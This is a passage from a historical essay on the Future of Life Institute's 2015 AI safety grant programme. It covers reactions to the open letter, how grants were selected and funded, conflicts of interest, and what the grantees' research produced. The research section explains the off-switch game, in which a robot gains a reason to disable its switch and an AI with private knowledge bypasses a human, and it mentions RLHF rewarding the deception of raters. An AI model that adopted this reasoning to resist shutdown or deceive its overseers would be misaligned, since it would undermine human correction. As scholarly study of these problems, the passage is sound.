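The second and third names on the list were Dietterich and Horvitz, then the president and a former president of AAAI. Two weeks after the letter, they gave their own view in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a guest post for a computing research blog. *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) developed that view further in October.

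Dietterich and Horvitz pointed out that most of the prominent people who warned of extinction came from outside computer science. They argued that an intelligence explosion runs counter to what is known about computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Many learning and reasoning problems become harder so quickly as they grow that even a much better machine would make limited progress. They still wanted computer scientists to investigate loss of control, though they judged the risks "very small and far in the future".

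Two of the letter's leading signatories considered five nearer-term risks more important: bugs, cyberattacks, machines that follow instructions too literally, confused handovers between people and machines, and effects on jobs and incomes. These correspond almost exactly to verification, security, validity, control and economics in the research document. The two signatories thus supported the short-term agenda in full, and supported studying the long-term one at lower priority.

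Dietterich and Horvitz called the third of these risks the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem. For example, a self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles per hour. This is also Russell's problem of the incomplete objective. Dietterich and Horvitz observed that many stories about runaway superintelligence are variations on it. They proposed a system that reasons about what people intend and asks when it is unsure. Researchers still disagreed about whether this would work for a system far more capable than its designers.

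### Andrew Ng and the sceptics

Ng, who was at Baidu by then, is not on FLI's list of prominent signatories. In Splinter's 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no path from existing software to machines that "turn evil", and compared working on the problem to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He was more worried about jobs, the first topic in the research document.

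Ng's remark about evil machines was the kind of reply Russell complained about. But Ng also argued that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, so he did not know how to work on its dangers productively. This is a serious objection to the insurance analogy, because a homeowner knows roughly what a policy will pay, whereas research on a technology that does not yet exist may turn out to be useless. The best reply was to name problems people could already work on, as the research priorities document did. For one of them, inverse reinforcement learning, it cites a paper that Ng wrote with Russell in 2000.

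Psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on Slate Star Codex, responded to articles that cited Ng and LeCun as evidence that real AI researchers were unworried. Alexander listed ten living researchers with strong views on superintelligence or its risks, among them Legg, Sutton and David McAllester, who had led a group on long-term control for the AAAI panel. The list was hand-picked, so it can refute the claim that no serious researcher was concerned without showing how common the concern was.

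Alexander also thought the two camps agreed on more than the press suggested. Both accepted that human-level AI was not close and that nobody should ban AI research. FLI summarised the post approvingly. *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* (2015) concluded that researchers agreed that "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". Like the letter, this conclusion left open how much research the risks deserved.

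### The Luddite Award

The most hostile response came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns against obstacles to new technology. On June 30, 2015, it held a debate on superintelligence with Russell, Soares, the AI researchers Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin, and ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson (Krakovna, 2015, *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*). According to InsideSources, Atkinson supported funding for safety measures but thought talk of doomsday was damaging technological progress. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* quotes Soares as saying at the event that the call to action "is not, 'Stop doing AI.'"

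In December, ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award. Three days later, Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that they wanted AI research to continue and that keeping AI beneficial was the way to ensure it did. ITIF had called superhuman AI "a long, long way off", but Russell and Tegmark argued that this was no reason to wait, because the hardest questions might take decades to answer. They also pointed out that investment in AI had grown during the two years of debate, despite fears that talking about risk would scare away funding.

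ITIF's complaint fits Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" much better than it fits the letter, and ITIF (2016) acknowledged how much Musk had invested in AI research, including safety. Russell and Tegmark also overstated their support when they wrote that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed their agenda in two open letters. FLI had published a count of AI researchers only for the letter on autonomous weapons, and people could sign the first letter without accepting the long-term half of the agenda. In January 2016 the alarmists won the award with 27 per cent of a public vote on ten nominees.

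## How the first grants were selected and divided

Musk pledged $10 million to FLI on January 15, 2015, four days after the open letter appeared, for a worldwide research programme on keeping AI beneficial. He said he agreed with "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). The letter itself did not use the word "safety". Musk was already an adviser to CSER, which expected most of the money to go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015).

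### The call for proposals

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) dates the call for proposals to January 22, a week after the pledge. First proposals were due on March 1, and finalists' full proposals were due on May 17. FLI offered about $6 million and kept the other $4 million for later. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes two kinds of grant. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would support a small team for up to three years. Centre grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million would establish a research centre on AI policy and forecasting.

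Applicants had to show that their work would make AI more robust or beneficial, rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still help if AI greatly surpassed its current abilities, but near-term problems qualified if solving them was likely to be a first step. It also wanted work that other funders would pass over, and expected good candidates for its grants to be poor candidates for the National Science Foundation, a major US funder of academic research. FLI's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) warned that it would reject existing research that applicants had merely relabelled.

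Applicants first submitted a summary of 300 to 500 words (up to 1,000 for a centre), a draft budget of at most 200 words and a CV. A panel screened the nearly 300 applicants and invited some to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre. Anyone could be a principal investigator (the researcher who leads a grant-funded project and is responsible for it), even without academic credentials or earlier publications on the subject. An AI researcher who was merely curious about safety could therefore apply with an afternoon's work.

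Outside experts reviewed the full proposals, and a panel met in late June to decide on the awards. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Making a Difference Annual Report* gives the number of reviewers as 16. FLI described the outside reviewers as mostly professors of AI, law and economics, with some industry experts, but kept their names confidential.

Formally, FLI only recommended grants. It kept the money in a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity that makes grants on the account holder's advice. The charity, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, paid the researchers' institutions. FLI planned to review each project once a year and could recommend increasing, reducing or ending its funding.

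### Limits on budgets

Universities normally take part of each grant as overhead to pay for buildings and administration. FLI capped overhead at 15 per cent. If a university adds overhead to a project's direct costs, research costing $200,000 needs a grant of $230,000 at FLI's rate, compared with $300,000 at 50 per cent, a common rate for US federal grants. The cap left more of FLI's money for research, but professors sometimes needed their university's agreement to accept it.

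FLI also had to spend the $6 million of Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), in which Open Philanthropy explained its own contribution. This made it hard to fund short projects without leaving money unspent. If the panel gave $500,000 of the first year's money to one-year projects, it would have $1.5 million left for three-year projects. Those would use another $1.5 million in each of the next two years, leaving $1 million of the $6 million unspent.

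FLI also pressed finalists to ask for less money. In an email quoted by GiveWell, FLI predicted a much higher success rate for projects costing $250,000 than for those costing $500,000, and another significant increase at $100,000. It asked applicants to "do whatever you can to lower your project's budget". According to GiveWell, the advice favoured proposals under $100,000 and came from the AI experts who had reviewed the first round. Many small grants would bring more researchers into the subject than a few large ones, provided each grant was large enough to change what its recipient worked on.

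### Why Open Philanthropy joined

Open Philanthropy had named AI risk a priority in March 2015 and regarded FLI's competition as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. Its programme officer, Howie Lempel, had attended FLI's Puerto Rico conference. He read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. At the June panel it settled on $1,186,000, which it calculated would fund all the proposals the panel thought strongest.

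Open Philanthropy's grant was about a sixth of the combined $7,186,000, but it was more useful than its size suggests because FLI could spend it on short projects without breaking Musk's condition. Lempel also helped with the final budgets of about ten projects, including spreading their costs over three years. Open Philanthropy worried that good researchers might lose interest in AI safety if FLI turned them down, and it saw value in supporting the field's first formal call for proposals. It conceded that some of the projects would probably have received funding elsewhere, which fits poorly with FLI's aim of funding work that would not otherwise happen.

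Amodei, an adviser to the prospective donor Open Philanthropy, also joined the review panel and gave it a working machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy later reported that he had argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round and that ten of them did, probably only because of his support. Four of the ten won grants, so his support may have decided about one in nine of the awards. His role gave Open Philanthropy influence over the selection well before it had finalised its own grant, although the other panelists rejected at least four of his ten.

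### The award figures

According to FLI's annual report, 300 researchers requested $105 million, an average of $350,000 each. Thirty-seven of them, about 12 per cent, won grants. The awards listed in the report total $6,704,830, or 6.4 per cent of the money requested. The share of money awarded was lower than the share of applicants funded partly because FLI had reduced budgets.

FLI has also published three other totals. The "about $7 million" in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* is a rounded figure, and the $11 million in the title is Musk's whole pledge plus Open Philanthropy's grant. The annual report's headline figure is $7.1 million, which is closer to the $7,186,000 available than to the sum of the awards. FLI's current page on the programme, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million, which may be what the researchers finally received, since FLI could cut or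 end grants after each yearly review. FLI does not explain the last two figures on these pages, so the itemised sum is the best guide to what the panel decided.

The median award was $125,000. The mean was higher, about $181,000, because the Oxford-Cambridge centre received the maximum of $1.5 million. Ten of the 32 project grants fell below $100,000, the bottom of the advertised range, and the largest was $342,727. The smaller awards did not buy much. For example, Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI would together pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016 and a few extras.

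The table groups the awards by subject, based on their titles and FLI's summaries. A few could fit in another category. For example, Michael Wellman's project on AI threats to the financial system is under "other technical research" but is partly about economics.

| Subject | Awards | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning human values or building ethics into AI | 6 | $1,264,939 | 19% |
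| Reliability in uncertain or unfamiliar conditions | 5 | $961,049 | 14% |
| Mathematical proofs about software and AI agents | 3 | $337,563 | 5% |
| Other technical research | 11 | $1,468,282 | 22% |
| Projects on policy, law, ethics, economics and forecasting | 7 | $724,190 | 11% |
| Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |

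The technical projects varied widely. Owain Evans wanted to infer people's preferences from their choices. Existing methods assumed that people choose optimally, so a program might infer that a procrastinator doesn't care about the deadline. Dietterich planned to make systems act cautiously in situations their designers had not anticipated. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon proposed to extend a verification tool that engineers had already used to analyse an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI planned a more speculative project, studying simplified models of agents that do not resist correction.

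FLI had expected to spend about 50 per cent of the money on computer science, 35 per cent on policy, law, ethics and economics, and 15 per cent on education. The actual shares were about 60, 33 and 7 per cent, with most of the increase for computer science coming from education's share.

Seven awards went to organisations concerned with existential risk or effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. One went to Bostrom's centre, two to projects at MIRI, one to the Centre for Effective Altruism, one to a project led by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and two to educational programmes connected with the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. Together they came to $2,218,787, a third of the total. The share rises to 37 per cent if it includes the grants to Evans and Paul Christiano, who held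 them at universities but had close ties to these communities. Most of this money went to Bostrom's centre. The other six organisational awards made up 14 per cent of the money that did not go to the centre, and most of the rest went to university researchers in computer science.

### Conference guests and conflicts of interest

The Future of Life Institute's booklet of participants in the Puerto Rico conference lists 14 of the 37 principal investigators, and at least 13 of the 37 appear in the group photograph. The 14 listed received $3,574,167, or 53 per cent of the money. Excluding the grant to the Oxford-Cambridge centre, conference guests led 36 per cent of the projects and received 40 per cent of the money, so their grants were on average only slightly larger than the others.

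Guests probably had a better chance of winning than other applicants. If all 77 people in the booklet had applied, 18 per cent of them would have won, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. The success rate among guests who applied must have been higher than 18 per cent, because the 77 included investors, lawyers, Google employees and FLI's own founders, few of whom are likely to have applied. This doesn't prove favouritism, because FLI had invited many of these people for their research accomplishments or existing interest in the subject, and some had commented on the research priorities that FLI recommended to applicants as a source of topics. The other 23 winners are better evidence that the competition reached new people. They included Percy Liang of Stanford, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon and Daniel Weld of the University of Washington.

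Some recipients had ties to the organizers beyond attending a conference. Russell and Rossi, both on FLI's advisory board, received the two largest project grants, $342,727 and $275,000. Dewey, Russell's co-author on the research priorities, helped FLI run the competition, and Bostrom, his director at FHI, won the largest award. Russell and Bostrom were obvious candidates for funding in this field, and the panel might have chosen them without these ties. But outsiders cannot check whether reviewers with ties to an applicant stood aside, because FLI kept the reviewers' names confidential and is not known to have published any rules on recusal.

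Open Philanthropy disclosed its own connections much more fully. Nick Beckstead, who took part in its decision, was a research associate at FHI and a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Five applicants had ties to FHI, and the Centre for Effective Altruism and MIRI had each submitted two proposals. MIRI's former director worked for GiveWell, and its director at the time, Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. One applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several of its staff.

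GiveWell judged that the panel had chosen proposals on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or people already working on AI safety. Given these connections, its opinion is not independent, but in 2015 almost anyone who knew enough about AI safety to assess the proposals would have known some of the applicants.

### Complaints about the process

GiveWell's page is also the main source on problems with the grant process. Some applicants could not tell which research was eligible, and some were unsure when or whether to negotiate the overhead cap with their universities. Open Philanthropy later added that applicants had worried about who was on the review panel and about FLI's decision to make more but smaller grants.

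The most serious complaint was that the grants were too small to justify the effort of applying. A finalist might write 15 pages for $100,000 spread over three years. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing, although none of those it spoke to did. Other applicants with strong proposals, some from leading institutions, did drop out between the two rounds. GiveWell suspected that the pressure on budgets had contributed, but had not been able to ask them. Open Philanthropy was later surprised that many of the three-year projects averaged only about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.

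This problem was probably worst for mainstream AI researchers. Someone already committed to AI safety could use a small grant to keep going, as Grace did, but a professor with other funding had to decide whether it was worth changing direction for less than a student's salary.

Few of the winning projects were about deep learning, either, despite its part in AI's recent progress. Only one of the 37 titles mentions deep networks. That project, led by Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech, received $121,642, less than 2 per cent of the money, to study when a deep network's answers are likely to be wrong. GiveWell thought the withdrawals might partly explain the shortage. FLI also refused to pay for expensive equipment or computing facilities, and the grants were mainly for universities and other non-profits, while many leading deep learning researchers worked for companies.

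Open Philanthropy had its own difficulties with FLI, which was both its partner in choosing proposals and an organisation asking it for money. Before the second round, FLI passed on an estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy then read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. It thought a longer schedule and more advice from people experienced in such competitions in AI would have helped. It still called these problems minor compared with FLI's strengths and was very happy with the outcome. FLI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's account before publication, which may have softened the criticism.

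### The 2018 round and the rest of the pledge

FLI had planned to spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas proved most promising, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). In December 2017, it announced a second round limited to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks or learn to do so. *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) explained that AI safety had grown considerably since 2015, but that many of the newcomers worked on nearer-term problems. FLI kept the two-stage review and the overhead cap, and offered about $50,000 to $400,000 per project.

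In the second round, 181 teams requested $47 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Making a Difference Annual Report*. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten awards that add up to $2,000,036. The success rate was 5.5 per cent, less than half the 2015 rate, but the median award was higher, at about $222,000. Evans and Stefano Ermon of Stanford won in both rounds. The new recipients included Allan Dafoe, for a programme on the governance of AI, and Marcus Hutter, for a mathematical study of how to control a very general AI system.

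Conn wrote that both rounds were part of Musk's original $10 million. If Musk paid the full $6 million for the first round, the two rounds account for $8 million of his pledge. If all of Open Philanthropy's money went to the listed awards, Musk's share of the first round was about $5.5 million and his total for both rounds was about $7.5 million. Either way, at least $2 million of the pledge appears in neither list.

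Musk's $10 million probably arrived in instalments, since his condition limited spending to $2 million a year and FLI had to issue its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants. FLI's accounts for 2015 fit this. It spent $2.9 million that year, 89 per cent of it on research grants, which is about $2.6 million, or one instalment from Musk plus roughly half of Open Philanthropy's contribution. FLI's statements leave it unclear how the money was paid. On January 22, 2015, Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, wrote that Musk had "decided to donate" it, and nine days later Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* said that he "has donated" it.

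Musk's foundation gave FLI another $4 million in 2021, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022), but nothing connects that gift to the 2015 pledge. FLI's *Finances* credits him with seed funding for the first grant programme but gives no amount. The published awards account for at most $8 million of the $10 million he pledged. He may have paid the rest for other purposes or at another time.

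## What the grant-funded projects produced

Open Philanthropy reviewed the 2015 grants a year and a half into the projects. It repeated the Future of Life Institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops as a rough guide to how many researchers had encountered ideas about AI safety. Both numbers are generous. The institute's record lists 43 publications, presumably the same ones, but at least five are technical reports, working papers or preprints, and one dates from 2013, two years before the grants. The 87 workshops include any that grantees merely took part in, and the record describes only 16 that the programme paid for.

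### Open Philanthropy's judgement of the projects

Daniel Dewey, who made some of the main judgements in the review, had helped FLI run the competition before becoming Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Open Philanthropy mostly withheld the projects' names to avoid harming anyone's reputation. It also had low confidence in much of the sorting, because it had not evaluated the projects in depth.

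| Group | Projects | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the growth of the field | 4 | Particularly likely to be beneficial |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Worth considering for direct funding, and unlikely to have happened without the programme |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Some may have happened anyway, and Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded them |
| People and groups in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
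| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | Likely to be valuable, and Open Philanthropy later funded both |

The groups Open Philanthropy described cover at most 29 of the 37 projects, so it gave no view on at least eight. It described only nine as both promising and unlikely to have happened without the funding.

To assess the effect of its own contribution, Open Philanthropy also looked at about eight projects that had been below the funding cut-off when it decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected, though FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other budgets. Howie Lempel, who had represented Open Philanthropy in the competition, thought the benefits of taking part were worth the money but was less sure they were worth his time.

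According to the review, Open Philanthropy had also become somewhat more concerned that researchers might describe a project as AI safety and then continue with work they would have done anyway.

Open Philanthropy, the reviewer, had paid for some of the grants, one of the review's main judges had helped to run the competition, and FLI's staff read the page before publication. Open Philanthropy still said that it would not have funded a whole group of the projects, which makes the review more credible. The bigger problem is that the review has no comparison group. The finalists FLI rejected would have made a good one, since they had also written full proposals on AI safety, but nobody is known to have checked what they did next. The review therefore shows that most of the marginal projects were active, but not how much of the work depended on the grants. The individual projects give a better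 idea of that.

### Russell and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In his grant proposal, Stuart Russell promised a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provided that extension. Russell wrote the paper with three co-authors, including his doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

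In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches a person and infers what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in this as a solution to alignment. The first is that a robot that learns someone wants coffee could start wanting coffee itself, which is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of satisfying the person. The second is that the method assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, but someone who knows a robot is learning may prefer to teach it. Their paper therefore treats the situation as a game in which the human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on.

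In the paper's example, a person and a robot each take one turn. The person wants paperclips and staples, and values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The person goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, the first round is worth 1, but the robot learns that the preferences are nearly balanced and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. The person gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second.

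The same arithmetic shows when teaching is worthwhile. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and the balanced choice is worth 51, so the two are equal when θ = 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the person should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumes ordinary expert behaviour would expect one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, so it would misinterpret a good teacher's choice.

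Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid, using 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences for each of two versions of the task. Demonstrations designed to teach led to better results than expert demonstrations on all three measures. The simulation involved no human subjects, and finding the best strategies for a realistic task remained very difficult. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported a later experiment in which people completed a shared task more successfully with a cooperative robot than with one that used the ordinary method.

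The 2016 paper's acknowledgements list FLI, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, another defence contract, the Berkeley Deep Drive Center and Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible AI. FLI had warned in its call for proposals that good candidates for its grants would generally be poor candidates for DARPA. But DARPA also supported the best-known idea to come out of FLI's grant programme, so FLI can claim only part of the credit.

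### The off-switch game

The same four researchers then applied the idea to the problem that almost any goal gives a robot a reason to resist being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), they asked whether uncertainty about the goal would remove that reason. The acknowledgements again list FLI, along with several other funders, including Open Philanthropy.

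In the game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action, a rational person will allow it only when it is good, so proposing it is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by letting the person decide, even though it estimates that the action is probably good.

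In general, if U is the action's value to the person, the advantage of asking a rational person over the robot's next best option is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the example it is min{6, 4} = 4.

The result depends on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *p*, asking is worth 6 − 10*p*, which is better than acting only when *p* is below 0.4. A robot that is certain the action is good has nothing to learn from asking, so even a small chance that the person will make a mistake gives it a reason to disable the switch. Disabling it is sometimes the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not be able to switch the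 car off. But designers cannot solve the problem by making every robot very uncertain, because a robot with too little idea of what people want is useless.

Later work found another limit. The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two the deletion code was written for. Each of the four combinations is equally likely, with these values:

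| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the AI asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best strategy for both players, the AI bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time. Garber and colleagues also showed that giving the person more information can sometimes make the AI defer less. This is a serious limitation, because a very capable AI is likely to know many things that its users do not. The work came from Russell's centre, and Russell was a co-author.

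### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually call these models assistance games. Nearly a decade after the first paper, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reported that the approach had been tried only in simple settings. The dominant way to train AI assistants was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's answers and it learns to produce ones they rate highly. The paper objected that RLHF can reward a system for deceiving its raters and gives it little reason to ask what its user means.

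Laidlaw and colleagues tested the alternative to RLHF in Minecraft, where an assistant had to help a person build a house without seeing the plan. There were more than 10^400 possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier studies. The assistant predicted the plan and the person's next moves, then searched for helpful actions. In simulations, it built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced human actions from 245 to 179. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. The researchers did not compare it with full RLHF, which would have been hard to apply to the game, so its advantage over the dominant method remains unproven.

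Theoretical work has also continued. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the person and the assistant can average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the full planning problem as still too hard to solve while an assistant is operating.

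Russell's project started a line of research that remained active a decade later, though much of it still comes from his own group at Berkeley. Michael I. Jordan, a leading figure in mainstream machine learning, co-authored the 2026 guarantees, which suggests wider interest. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, where he continued to work on alignment.

### Evans and learning from people's mistakes

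Owain Evans proposed to infer what people want from choices that are not always sensible. The resulting paper, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), credited an FLI grant. It pointed out that a system watching someone smoke every day might conclude that they want to smoke, even if they are trying to quit.

The paper models this inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. A person with a *k* of 1 prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which feels like only $55. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days like $3.23, so the same person would rather wait the extra day. After 30 days, they will change their mind and take the $100.

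Evans and colleagues used this to interpret walks around a small map with a doughnut shop and a vegetarian café. In one walk, a person heads for the café but goes into the doughnut shop on the way. A standard model has to treat this as either a liking for doughnuts or random error. Theirs could infer that the person preferred the café but gave in to temptation. In another example, the person chose doughnuts in two walks out of three. A standard model inferred a preference for doughnuts, but theirs still gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café. When the researchers showed similar walks to 120 people, the most popular explanations also involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

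A probability of 59 per cent is only slightly better than a coin toss, and the model had to be given the possible kinds of bias in advance. Inferring preferences is hard because the same choices can come from many combinations of preferences and mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper by Evans and colleagues among earlier work on modelling people's mistakes, and considers people who are still discovering what they like. If such a person's choices improve enough over time, an observer can learn to pick the best option by copying the latest choice. But without stronger assumptions, no method can reliably recover how much the person values the alternatives.

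The paper appeared in December 2015, about three months after most of the projects were due to start, so much of the research was probably under way before the grant. Evans also wrote an online textbook on the method during the grant period. He later founded Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley that studies deception and other unwanted behaviour in language models. His co-author Andreas Stuhlmüller founded Ought, a nonprofit that studied how AI could help people reason, and then the company Elicit.

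### Liang, Steinhardt and Dietterich on detecting failure

Two other projects dealt with systems that fail without warning. Percy Liang noted in his proposal that machine learning systems "happily continue to predict and act" on inputs completely unlike those they were trained on. FLI's list connects his grant to two papers. For one of them, *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision*, Liang and colleagues built a program that answered a question only if every rule consistent with its training examples gave the same answer. Otherwise it returned "don't know".

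The other, by Jacob Steinhardt and Liang, describes a way to estimate how often a system is wrong on new data without having the right answers. A simplified version uses several classifiers that answer the same yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability *a*, two of them agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Agreement of 82 per cent therefore implies that each is right 90 per cent of the time, assuming they do better than guessing. If agreement falls to 58 per cent after the system goes into use, accuracy has fallen to 70 per cent, and an operator can find this out without checking any answers. With three classifiers, the method works even if their accuracies differ. But it fails if something such as fog causes them all to make mistakes at once, because they may then agree on the wrong answer.

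Thomas Dietterich used the term "unknown unknowns" for situations that designers had not anticipated. In the most closely related paper on FLI's list, Siddiqui and colleagues work out how much ordinary data a program needs before it can reliably recognise something unusual. The same theory is useful for safety and for detecting fraud and faulty equipment.

Dietterich may have had more influence through his talks. In February 2016 he gave his presidential address to AAAI on making AI robust, and that year he spoke on related subjects at two White House workshops and in China. With Steinhardt, Liang and others, he organised the workshop "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. One organiser wrote on FLI's page that a research community was "coalescing nicely around these questions". Open Philanthropy also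 thought the workshop had helped to build the field, though Steinhardt was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs has since become a common topic in machine learning research, and much of that work has no connection with FLI. Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and became a professor at Berkeley, where he continued to work on safety. Liang went on to direct Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which evaluates large AI models.

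### Christiano and human oversight

Paul Christiano proposed training AI systems to do what a human overseer would have decided if asked. He wanted to avoid both the delay of having a person approve every decision and the danger of letting a system pursue a wrong goal on its own. For example, a scheduling assistant might ask its user about one decision in a hundred and make the other 99 by predicting the user's answer. He noted that the system might predict the overseer wrongly, and that the overseer might not understand a decision well enough to judge it.

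FLI's list contains no publication by Christiano, but in 2017 he was the first author of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, written with Dario Amodei, DeepMind's Shane Legg and others. People compared pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and the system trained on those predictions. The system needed human feedback on less than 1 per cent of its behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite the paper first among the work that enabled large language models to follow instructions. The method developed into the RLHF that Laidlaw and colleagues want to replace.

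Of all the ideas connected with these grantees, this one has had by far the most practical use. It closely resembles Christiano's proposal, because in both a system learns to predict human judgements and seldom has to ask for them. But there is no public evidence that FLI's money paid for the 2017 research, which Christiano did at OpenAI with colleagues there and at DeepMind. He was already writing about these problems before the grant and would probably have continued without it. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, and in 2024 the US government's AI Safety Institute made him its head of AI safety.

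### Bostrom's centre

The largest grant is the hardest to assess. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) announced that the money would make FHI the world's largest research institute working on responses to smarter-than-human AI. The new Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence was to bring together computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts from Oxford and Cambridge.

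By late 2016, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had credited the centre with two workshops. One was a large meeting on how to control advanced AI. The other, on policy, included two exercises in which participants looked for weaknesses in their own plans and in global security. FLI also listed Bostrom's technical report on whether AI developers should share their work openly, and a paper in which FHI's Stuart Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau showed how some learning systems can be interrupted repeatedly without learning to avoid interruption.

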